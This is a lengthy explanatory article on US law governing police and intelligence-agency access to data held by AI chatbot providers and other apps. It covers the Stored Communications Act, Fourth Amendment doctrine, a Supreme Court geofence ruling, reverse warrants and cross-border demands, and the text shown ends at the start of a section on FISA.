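# Government access to user data held by AI and consumer apps

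## What AI and consumer apps store, and how governments obtain it

Government access to user data means police, intelligence services and other state agencies collecting information that private companies hold about their users. The practice is older than the public web. In 1990 the US Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a Texas publisher, and seized a computer holding the private messages of people who used the firm's bulletin board. In *How Cops Can Get Your Private Online Data*, an article for the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mir and Mackey (2025) treat the raid as an early example of a now familiar kind of overbroad seizure.

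Phone companies, email providers and social networks have dealt with such demands ever since. Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), now receive them too, and their records can be unusually personal. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology observed that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. He made the remark at a meeting that *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises for the Global Network Initiative, a body of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. US law matters most because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, though many of their users are not.

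### What a chatbot provider holds

US law divides this material into content and non-content data. Content data is what a user wrote, uploaded or received, including prompts and the chatbot's replies. Non-content data is records about an account or its use, such as a name, an email address, payment details, IP addresses and login times. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Contents"*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, explains that "contents" covers the substance, purport or meaning of a communication, but not who the parties were or the fact that they communicated.

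How hard user data is to get depends on whether it is content or non-content data. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks US agencies for a warrant before it discloses content. For non-content data, it also accepts a subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval. This distinction comes from the Stored Communications Act (SCA) of 1986.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), revised in September, lists what the company collects from consumer accounts. The main items sort roughly like this:

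| Kind of data | What OpenAI collects | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Name, contact details, date of birth, payment information, transaction history | Non-content |
| Logs and device | IP address, browser, device identifiers, date and time of each request, features used | Non-content |
| Location | Rough area from the IP address; GPS position if the user shares it | Non-content |
| Advertising | Ad history and interests of users on the Free and Go plans; purchase data from advertisers | Non-content |
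| Address book | Phone contacts, if the user connects them, including people who have never used the service | Arguable |
| Conversations | Prompts, replies, files, images, audio, video | Content |
| Connected services | Material from email, calendars and online drives | Content |

Anthropic may also check a user's age or identity. According to PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026), the company can then receive an image of an identity document, a photo or video of the user's face and a template of the face's geometry. Such a check would link an account opened under a nickname to the user's legal name.

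Information that the company infers is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the feature draws on past chats, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that its newer version continually updates a summary of whatever seems relevant. Suppose the summary records that a user has diabetes and is looking for a new job. The user may never have typed that sentence, but it concerns the substance of what they did type, so it fits the legal definition of contents fairly well. Saved memories are also stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a conversation about a pregnancy can leave a memory of it behind. The summary that users can inspect may omit some of what the system draws on.

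Agents, which are chatbots that carry out tasks in other software, add to the data that apps store. ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, where it reads pages, fills in forms and works inside accounts that the user has signed in to. It keeps cookies and signed-in sessions for later tasks, though OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does not store the username and password. OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn, also took screenshots of its browser window. OpenAI kept these until the user deleted the conversation, and for up to 90 days afterward, according to its *ChatGPT agent*.

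The chat itself often holds the more lasting record of data from connected apps. When ChatGPT uses a connected Gmail or Google Drive account to answer a question, the data it used stays in the saved conversation, and OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting the app later does not remove it. Anthropic's policy is similar. In the wording that PPC Land quotes, whatever Claude retrieves from another service "becomes part of your Inputs". An email stored by one company can therefore end up in another company's records, and an investigator can ask either company for it. Still, an agent may read far more than its provider keeps. Abdalla summarizes O'Shaughnessy as saying that governments can get only what a company collects and retains, and that it matters whether the company can link the data to a particular user.

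Other consumer services store different kinds of data. End-to-end encrypted messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal can hand over account details and some usage records, but not messages. A phone backup copies much of the device, including photos and messages, and may contain those same chats in a form the backup company can read. A location service holds almost nothing that users wrote, but its non-content log of where a phone spent each night and working day can reveal a home address, an employer or a clinic.

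### Retention and encryption

OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then erases them within 30 days unless it needs to keep them for security or legal reasons. It erases Temporary Chats automatically within 30 days. Anthropic also erases deleted conversations within 30 days, but its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) sets a five-year retention period for the data of users who let the company train its models on their chats.

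Companies set these periods, but the law can suspend them. Under section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an agency can ask a provider to preserve records it already has while the agency seeks a warrant or order. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the agency renews the request. For example, if a user deletes a chat on 1 March and police send a preservation request on 20 March, a company that has not yet erased the chat must keep a copy until 18 June, or until 16 September if police renew the request.

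Private litigation can also affect what companies store. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order included chats that users had deleted, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* (2025).

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, so government access depends on who has the key. Encryption in transit protects a prompt on its way to the company's servers, where the company unscrambles it. Many services then encrypt the data they store but keep the keys themselves. A thief who steals a disk can't read it, but the company can still read the data and produce it in response to a warrant. With end-to-end encryption, only the users' devices hold the keys, so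 the company can't provide the data in readable form.

End-to-end encryption suits messaging because the server only has to pass the text along, but a chatbot's model needs readable text to compute a reply. According to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025), features such as long-term memory also require OpenAI to keep its access to user data. During the *Times* litigation, OpenAI said its long-term plans included encrypting messages on the user's device so that even the company could not read them. As a partial alternative, OpenAI already lets certain Enterprise and Edu workspaces manage the master encryption key in their own systems. Confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area of the hardware, is another approach.

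### Five routes to the data

Most of the law and most of the published figures concern compelled disclosure, in which a company hands over data because a warrant, order, subpoena, directive or letter requires it. The agency seldom accesses the company's computers directly. Section 2703 does not require an officer to be present when a provider carries out a warrant, so in practice the company's staff run the search and send the results. OpenAI takes requests through an online portal. Its policy requires each request to specify the account, the records sought and the period they cover, and the company promises to supply only the data specified in the legal process.

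A company may also disclose data voluntarily in an emergency. Section 2702 of the SCA, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records* (2026), forbids providers to voluntarily disclose message contents to anyone, or customer records to a government, unless an exception applies. One exception permits, but does not require, disclosure when the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it without delay. OpenAI asks officers who invoke this exception to explain why they have no time to obtain legal process. The company reports that it received 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in one case. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. OpenAI's privacy policy reserves broader discretion, including to share data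 with authorities when the company decides that a user has broken its terms or the law, but it still needs one of the statute's exceptions where the SCA covers the data.

Government agencies that buy user data rely on a gap in the same section. A provider may not volunteer customer records to a government, but it may give non-content records to "any person other than a governmental entity". That includes data brokers, which can then sell the records to an agency. In March 2026 Kash Patel, the FBI's director, confirmed to the Senate Intelligence Committee that the bureau buys commercially available data. When Senator Ron Wyden asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data, Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools" (FedScoop, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that this testimony reversed what Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, had told Congress in 2023, and that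 the bureau needs no warrant for such purchases.

Customs and Border Protection has also tracked phones with location data from the online advertising industry, according to an internal government document obtained by 404 Media and described in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026). Both disclosures concern phone movements, and neither is evidence that any agency has bought chatbot conversations. Anthropic says that it does not sell user data and that Claude carries no advertising. OpenAI shows ads on its Free and Go plans and shares limited information with some marketing partners.

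Police can also bypass the company by seizing a device. If a phone is unlocked and signed in to a chatbot app, they can read the whole saved history, and encryption between the phone and the server does not prevent this. A little data may remain on a computer even without a connection, because the ChatGPT app can store chat titles on a Mac, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. Since the Supreme Court decided *Riley v. California* in 2014, officers have generally needed a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest.

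Congress addressed interception, the capture of data in transit, in the same 1986 act that created the SCA. Wendy Seltzer's law-course page *Privacy from Government* explains that one title of the act covers real-time capture of contents, another covers stored data, and a third covers devices that record only which numbers or addresses a line connects to. *Privacy*, a Congressional Research Service overview of the act, describes the government's power to conduct such surveillance as narrowly confined. Encryption in transit limits it further in practice, because someone tapping the line between a user and a chatbot sees only which service the user contacted, when, and roughly how much data passed. An agency that wants the words usually has to get them from the company or the device.

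### Three invented users

Three hypothetical users of the same hypothetical US chatbot show how much depends on what an agency knows at the start. The company keeps chats in readable form until users delete them, and the chatbot has a memory feature.

Local detectives want to charge the Ohio suspect, a US citizen, with fraud. They have a name and an email address, so they can tell the company which account they want, and they can also try to seize the suspect's phone. Their main tool is a warrant under the Stored Communications Act (SCA).

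The Lyon engineer is a French citizen who designs satellite parts. Nobody suspects the engineer of a crime, but a US intelligence agency would like to know what the engineer's employer is building. Before Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) expired in June 2026, the agency could have looked to it, since it allowed the targeting of foreigners abroad without an individual court order. If the company holding the engineer's data were set up like OpenAI, whose Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area, American police would normally have to send their request through diplomatic or mutual legal assistance channels and Irish legal process.

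Investigators know the user only by a phrase typed into the chatbot, which they found in a screenshot on a web forum. They want the company to search everyone's conversations and name whoever wrote it. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, one that describes behaviour and seeks the users who match it. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, which these investigators cannot do. Stanford CIS (2025), writing about a real warrant for a ChatGPT user's identity, asked whether OpenAI can search for a particular prompt at all, how far back, and with how much effort. In that case, Abdalla recounts, the user had shared the prompts with an undercover FBI officer.

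### Why no single source settles the subject

The secrecy rules differ by legal route. Courts often seal warrants while an investigation lasts, and some stay sealed long afterwards. An agency that obtains only non-content records under section 2703 has no duty to tell the user. OpenAI's policy is to warn users before it discloses their data, but a gag order can forbid it from telling them or the public. The FBI can demand limited non-content records through National Security Letters, which don't need a judge's approval and usually include a gag order. The FISA Court hears surveillance applications mostly in secret, and the government classifies its opinions and releases them late, in part or never. Companies may report the number of national-security demands they receive only in ranges such as 0 to 499, so a company with none reports the same range as one with 400.

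Data purchases and device seizures are even harder to count, because the government can do both without sending the chatbot company a demand. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data.

Public knowledge of government access comes from several kinds of evidence, each with different gaps. Statutes and published rulings establish what an agency may do, but not how often it does it. Transparency reports, which companies publish periodically, count the demands but include very little about the reasons for them. Court records can describe a single demand in detail, but only if they have been unsealed. Companies' policies, lawsuits and public refusals are evidence of how they behave, though a company that complies quietly leaves little trace. Technical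 designs indicate what a company is able to read, but cases in which a company using such a design faced a real legal demand are a better test. Studies of benefit and harm have the least evidence to draw on, because agencies choose which successes to publicise and many of the people whose data they collected never find out.

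## The law on police access to stored chats

Police who want chats from the company that stores them must comply with both the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and the Stored Communications Act (SCA), a statute that adds further protection. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), Congress passed the SCA partly because senators feared that the Constitution might not cover data on a computer that someone else controls. The U.S. Supreme Court changed the constitutional rules in *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), a case about phone locations that bears on much of what people keep on company servers.

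Under a test from *Katz v. United States* (1967), police carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search usually requires a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what police may look for. If obtaining the data isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply, and police need only satisfy the statute.

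### Bank records, emails and phone locations

The third-party doctrine is the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. It comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank and its employees saw them in the ordinary course of business. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. The Court reasoned that a customer who reveals something to a company takes the risk that the company will pass it to the government. A broad reading of the doctrine would cover nearly everything users store on a company's servers.

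In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, refused to extend the rule in *United States v. Miller* to email. Fraud investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails of Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements, by serving his internet provider with a subpoena and a court order that required less than probable cause. The judges compared the provider to a post office because it carried messages to other people, whereas Miller's bank received his cheques for its own use. They held that police need a warrant for emails and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional so far as it allowed anything less. Warshak still could not exclude the emails from his trial, because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith. The ruling binds courts in only four states, but Pfefferkorn's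 *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* describes a warrant requirement for user content as standard among technology companies since then.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to, again with a court order that fell short of a warrant. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that getting seven or more days of such records is a search. It declined to apply the third-party doctrine because the records revealed intimate details of Carpenter's life and because he had not really shared them, since a phone logs its location automatically and people can hardly live without one. Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* standing.

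### *Chatrie v. United States*

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, at gunpoint and left with $195,000. Security footage and witnesses suggested that he had been on the phone as he approached. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, a reverse warrant that covers a place and a time. It required Google to search its Location History data for phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. Location History logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

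Google found 19 users and supplied their movements without names. Police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, inside and outside the circle. Police then picked three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential neighbourhood straight after it. He pleaded guilty but appealed over the location data.

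The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, found that Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It placed a phone within about 20 metres, while a cell tower placed it only within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. It also took some 720 readings a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. Kagan found that the data belonged more to the user as well, because Google's users consulted and edited their location logs like a journal, while few people know that phone companies keep tower records. She compared the logs to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

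The government mainly argued that two hours of data is too little to count. Kagan replied that even a short log can show a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much an officer finds. Katz won his case even though it involved only 18 minutes of recorded phone calls.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, while nobody chooses to generate tower records. Kagan pointed out that Google prompted users repeatedly, sometimes warning that a device would not work correctly without the feature, and did not explain how often or how precisely it would track them. Her broader answer, which matters more for other services, was that almost everything on a smartphone needs some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or uploading a photo. She concluded that people don't forfeit their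 privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would discard both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked whether the location log was one of Chatrie's "effects", an 18th-century term for personal property. Google's terms described it as the user's information, and Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch reasoned that Chatrie had entrusted his property to Google without giving up ownership, much as a diner hands car keys to a valet. He concluded that police searched that property when they compelled Google to look through it.

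Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the third-party doctrine covered the case. Chatrie had given Google his location in return for a service, and Google used it for its own business, including advertising, just as Miller's bank kept records for its own purposes. Alito also argued that Chatrie had no property claim, because police received a spreadsheet of facts about his movements and nobody owns facts. Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the question, and Amy Coney Barrett joined much of the rest. Barrett also wrote a short dissent, in which she accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed movements he made in public.

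Kagan's majority sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, which must now examine each step for probable cause and particularity. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the later steps unlawful without waiting for that review. Police had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and they cut the list only because Google insisted.

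Chatrie himself probably won't benefit from the ruling. Courts usually admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a warrant later found defective, and the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this good-faith exception will defeat his claim. Carpenter lost on the same ground when his case returned to the Sixth Circuit.

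### How far the ruling reaches chatbot histories

Kagan limited her holding to location information, so chatbot users cannot rely on it directly, but much of her reasoning also fits chats. Like the emails and calendars she listed, a saved chat contains the user's own words, and the user can return to it. Saved chats also let police look back at someone they had no reason to suspect at the time. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* summarises a conference panel held before the ruling, where lawyers argued that chats are even more sensitive than location records because people use them to think through illness, belief and relationships. The panel also argued that chatbots are becoming as indispensable as phones, but that matters less now because Kagan refused to make protection depend on how many people use a feature.

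Lawyers who have studied the decision differ mainly in how far they extend it. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, a client alert from a law firm that advises technology companies on these demands, predicts that courts will more readily protect data that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, reads the opinion as offering three grounds for protection, each sufficient alone: the sensitivity of the data, the method of surveillance and the amount of data police gather. A long chat history would qualify on sensitivity and amount. Solove answers only "maybe" to whether the government can still buy personal data from brokers.

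Email is the item on Kagan's list closest to a chat, but a prosecutor could point out that an email provider carries a message to somebody else, while a chatbot company runs the machine the user is writing to. In *Warshak*, the judges protected email partly because the provider was not its intended recipient. A prompt might be more like Miller's cheque, which the bank had to read to do what he asked.

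Kagan's account of sharing partly answers this objection. She asked whether the user had shared the data in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a rash wants software to process the question, which is different from wanting the company's staff to read it. The answer is weaker if the company trains its models on the chat or uses it to choose advertisements, because Alito relied on that kind of business use. The Perkins Coie panel warned that a court might also find less privacy where a user relies on agents or plug-ins that pass the data to several other companies.

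The Supreme Court vote count still looks favourable to users. Justice Gorsuch's property theory fits chats well because users can typically reread, export and delete them. Justice Alito's distinction between a file and the facts in it would help the government less, because police who demand a conversation want the text itself.

The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that federal courts had apparently not decided whether the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot histories. The closest rulings come from other kinds of disputes, and some of their language is unfavorable to users. In February 2026, a federal court in New York let prosecutors use documents that a defendant, Heppner, had created with Claude. Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI* (2026) reports that the court found users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations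 with a publicly available AI platform. In the copyright litigation over 20 million ChatGPT logs, another judge in the same district observed that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, according to the National Law Review.

Neither ruling settles the constitutional question. The first concerned attorney-client privilege, which people normally lose by telling an outsider, and the second concerned evidence in a private lawsuit. Both also came before *Chatrie*, in which the majority rejected the idea that using a service amounts to voluntary exposure.

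Users can lose protection by sharing a conversation with another person. The Sixth Circuit has held that a man convicted over a gang kidnapping had no reasonable expectation of privacy in an Instagram group chat that police took from another member, Law360 reports in *6th Circ. Says Gang Member Can't Nix Group Chat Warrant*. By the same logic, a user who sends a chatbot transcript to a friend could not object when police find it on the friend's phone.

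### The Stored Communications Act step by step

Regardless of what the Constitution requires, a company covered by the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may hand over user data only under one of the act's procedures or exceptions. Section 2703 sets out three main kinds of legal process, and each can be used to get any data that a weaker kind can.

| Legal process | Approval and standard | What it adds |
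|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | An agency, prosecutor or grand jury issues it, usually without a judge | Name, address, session times and lengths, length and type of service, IP addresses, means of payment |
| Section 2703(d) order | A judge finds specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other non-content records, such as a log of which features an account used |
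| Warrant | A judge finds probable cause | Content data, including messages and files |

The table gives the rule that investigators generally follow for content, but the 1986 statute protects users less. It permits police to use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order, with notice to the user, for messages more than 180 days old and for material held by what the act calls a remote computing service. The *Warshak* judges rejected this lower standard, and Kagan's treatment of email makes it harder to defend anywhere in the country, but Congress left the text in place.

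The Constitution also now protects location data more strongly than the statute does. The act treats a location log as a non-content record, which police can get with a section 2703(d) order, as the investigators in *Carpenter* did. But since *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, police normally need a warrant for phone location data, however short the period. The UNC School of Government gives the Starbucks app as an example, because the app's privacy notice allows Starbucks to collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it keeps them. Police can still get names, payment details and IP addresses more easily, because the justices did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

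#### Preservation requests

Police can use a preservation request to make a company keep a copy of an account's existing records before they have the legal process needed to see it. The request needs no judge's approval and no stated level of suspicion, and the officer has no duty to tell the user. It does not oblige the company to save future messages. In *Warshak*, investigators had also asked the provider to keep future emails, which Judge Damon Keith criticised in a separate opinion as a form of back-door wiretapping.

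Courts have not firmly settled whether preservation is itself a seizure. If it is, the Fourth Amendment applies before police read anything. Courts define a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Gorsuch cited *People v. Seymour* (2023), in which the Colorado Supreme Court found that police had interfered with a suspect's possession of his search history by copying it. A defendant could make the same argument about a preserved chat.

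#### Gag orders and notice

Police who use a warrant for content have no duty under the SCA to notify the user. Companies often want to notify the user themselves, but section 2705 allows the government to ask a court to stop them. The judge must issue a gag order if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation. The order lasts as long as the judge considers appropriate. In 2017 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to ask for a year or less in ordinary cases.

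Secrecy weakens the other safeguards. Criminal defendants can usually learn of the warrant and challenge it, but a user whose chats turned out to be irrelevant may never learn that an officer read them.

#### Emergencies

The SCA's emergency exception covers content as well as account records. The company decides whether there is an emergency, based on what the police tell it, and the act does not require a judge to review the disclosure afterwards. *Chatrie* leaves this exception in place, since Kagan noted that the ruling does not cast doubt on warrantless searches in genuine emergencies. A company may also decide not to alert police, as OpenAI did when it banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, according to CP24's *U.S.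 judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### Data stored abroad

Until 2018 it was unclear whether an American warrant could require a company to hand over data stored on a foreign server. Microsoft had refused to produce emails from a data centre in Dublin, and a federal appeals court agreed with the company in 2016. While the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, and the justices dismissed the case as moot. The act added section 2713, which requires a provider to preserve or disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

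Whether a warrant reaches stored chats therefore depends more on who controls them than on where they are kept. OpenAI asks American police to use Irish legal process for its European users, but that policy would not by itself defeat a warrant. A court would ask whether the American company can retrieve the records. The company has a better argument against the warrant if an Irish subsidiary alone controls them, and a poor one if engineers in San Francisco can routinely open them.

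The CLOUD Act also lets a provider ask a court to cancel or change a demand for content if the user is neither an American nor living in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a qualifying foreign country. A country qualifies only by signing an agreement with the US government. Agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia took effect in 2022 and 2024. Both are reciprocal, so British police, for example, can send certain orders directly to American companies rather than through the Justice Department. Where no agreement exists, a company facing a real conflict between American and foreign law can only make a general request that the court respect the other country's interests.

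### Whether the act covers chatbots at all

The SCA applies only when both the data and the company fit definitions that Congress wrote long before today's chatbots existed. The data must be the contents of an electronic communication or a record about a customer. The company must be either an electronic communication service, which lets users send or receive communications, or a remote computing service, which the act defines as providing the public with "computer storage or processing services".

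Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, argue in a paper for *Lawfare* that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. According to Pfefferkorn's summary, they use the act's legislative history to argue that a prompt counts as "contents" even though no second person receives it, and that AI companies are at least "remote computing services".

Pfefferkorn also argues from ordinary web browsing. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that a browser's exchange with a website is an electronic communication, even though only a computer answers. Judges have disagreed about which parts of the exchange are contents, but search queries and information typed into web forms have qualified, and a prompt closely resembles both. Pfefferkorn treats the chatbot's reply as contents too, because it is information about the substance of the communication.

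The wording of section 2703 supports the view that it covers a chatbot's replies. Its provisions on remote computing services cover material "created by means of computer processing of communications" that a customer sent. Congress was thinking of 1980s data-processing companies, to which businesses sent payroll or inventory files, but the phrase also describes a generated answer well.

The best textual argument against coverage is in the same section. Its rules for remote computing services apply only to material that a provider holds solely to store or process for the customer and has no authority to read for other purposes. A company whose terms let it train models on users' chats may not meet the second condition. A saved conversation also fits poorly within the rules for communication services, which protect messages in temporary storage on the way to a recipient and backup copies of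 them. The Perkins Coie panel thought that many chatbots are probably covered but conceded that the act's technical and dated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT logs in lawsuits that survivors, victims' families and the provincial government brought against OpenAI. OpenAI had invoked the SCA to keep the logs secret, but Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, CP24 reports. The ruling is limited because OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy in a civil case, and no police force was asking for the logs. Another court could hear a fuller argument and reach the opposite conclusion.

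The federal government seems to assume that the act applies. In the 2025 warrant for a ChatGPT user's identity, a Homeland Security Investigations agent cited section 2703 as the legal basis. Pfefferkorn reads this as close to a concession, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied the language from a standard form.

If a court ruled that the SCA doesn't cover chatbots, users would lose the statutory warrant requirement and the ban on companies volunteering their chats to outsiders, leaving them with an untested Fourth Amendment claim. The government would also lose powers, because preservation requests, section 2705 gag orders and the CLOUD Act's overseas reach apply only to covered providers. Police would have to rely on ordinary search warrants, which federal judges can generally issue only for places within their own districts.

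Even if the SCA applies, it has no rule excluding evidence that police obtained by violating it, as Perkins Coie notes. So a defendant who wants to suppress a chat log has to win on constitutional grounds.

### The dispute over reverse warrants

A reverse warrant can start from either a place or a search term. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an arson case in which police ask a search company for everyone who looked up the address in the fifteen days before the fire. A warrant could start from a chatbot prompt in the same way.

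Critics object that such warrants are too broad by design. Brian Owsley, a former federal magistrate judge cited by Stanford CIS, observes that a traditional warrant starts with a suspect and that keyword warrants reverse the process. Police may have good reason to think one of the people near a burning house set the fire, but no particular reason to suspect any one of them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority the Fourth Amendment was written to abolish.

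Paul Ohm of Georgetown Law also makes a statutory objection. According to Pfefferkorn's summary of his paper for *Lawfare*, he argues that the SCA probably doesn't authorise reverse searches and that they also likely violate the Fourth Amendment. Section 2703 gives the statutory claim some support because it refers to records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests a particular customer whom police already have in mind. Courts often read the singular in a statute to include the plural, though, so the wording alone is unlikely to settle the matter. If a court accepted the statutory claim, police couldn't use section 2703 for reverse searches unless Congress authorised them, and judges could avoid the constitutional question.

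Supporters of the warrants focus on whether the place to be searched probably holds evidence. In *Chatrie*, the government argued that police had probable cause to believe Google's database held information that would help solve the robbery. Existing law partly supports this argument. As Kagan explained, the judge must ask whether evidence is probably in the place searched, and earlier cases do not require the owner of that place to be a suspect. Kagan also stressed that a warrant must not become a wide-ranging exploratory search. The Fourth Circuit now has to reconcile that limit with the probable cause test.

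How broad a search is depends on when it happens. If it happens only when police receive results, a warrant that returns a single account looks modest. Gorsuch instead took the view that the government searches people's property as soon as it compels a company to look through the data. On that view, a demand to find one sentence in a chatbot's records could be a search of every user's conversations, even if the company reports a single match.

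Warrants based on prompts might be narrower than warrants based on location, because hundreds of innocent people can walk past a credit union, but very few will type the same unusual forty-word question. The Perkins Coie panel expected courts to be more receptive to precisely tailored demands for chats than to lists of common search terms. The 2025 ChatGPT warrant is a borderline case. The Congressional Research Service describes it as possibly the first reverse warrant for chatbot data, while Stanford CIS considers it properly limited to one user. A warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to obtain abortion pills would be broader, but *Chatrie* does not establish exactly where judges should draw the line between the two.

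### The Ohio suspect and the unidentified user

The Ohio detectives know whose account they want, so the legal steps are clear. They can send a preservation request on the first day. A subpoena will get them the account holder's name, payment method, login times and IP addresses, which may show whether the suspect was online when a fraudulent transfer went through. For the chats, the uploaded files and the chatbot's memory of the suspect, they should get a warrant from an Ohio judge. *Warshak* binds federal courts in Ohio and will carry weight in the state's own courts.

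The warrant should name the account, the suspected fraud and the relevant dates. A demand for the suspect's entire history, including conversations about a divorce or a medical diagnosis, would invite a challenge for lack of particularity. If the detectives make a mistake that the judge also misses, the good-faith exception will probably keep the evidence admissible. If they get the chats with a subpoena instead of a warrant, they will find it much harder to claim good faith in a circuit that ruled against that practice in 2010.

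Investigators looking for the unidentified user have only a phrase from a screenshot. A subpoena can obtain a customer's name, but they can't use one to ask the company who typed the phrase. The company would have to search people's conversations to answer, and its reply would reveal that a particular person had written those words. That information is content, so the SCA, if it applies, would require a warrant, and the warrant would raise the dispute over reverse searches. A judge in Texas would have to deal with the Fifth Circuit's ruling on general warrants, while a judge in Virginia has no final answer until the Fourth Circuit decides Chatrie's case again.

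Tracing the screenshot may be less contentious. Police could subpoena the forum for the poster's IP address, then subpoena the internet provider for the name linked to that address. This would identify the person who posted the screenshot, who may not be the person who typed the prompt, but it wouldn't require searching a stranger's chats.

The legal basis for a demand may stay secret even after the demand becomes public. The FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but the warrant was still under seal when Pfefferkorn wrote about it, so she could not tell whether the FBI had used the SCA. Police can also seek chats without going to the company, by asking to search a person's phone. Michael Price, a lawyer at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told *The Washington Post* that when officers ask, "most people consent", according to TechSpot.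 The SCA does not apply to such a search because it regulates what providers disclose, and police do not need a warrant if the person consents.

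## The law on intelligence-agency access

Intelligence agencies usually want information rather than evidence for a trial, and Congress has written separate rules for how they may get data from companies. Most of these rules are in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which governs intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces the law to two problems. A Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, had found that federal agencies spied on people without warrants because of their political views. The Supreme Court had declined to decide whether a president needed a warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance.

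### Individual orders and Section 702

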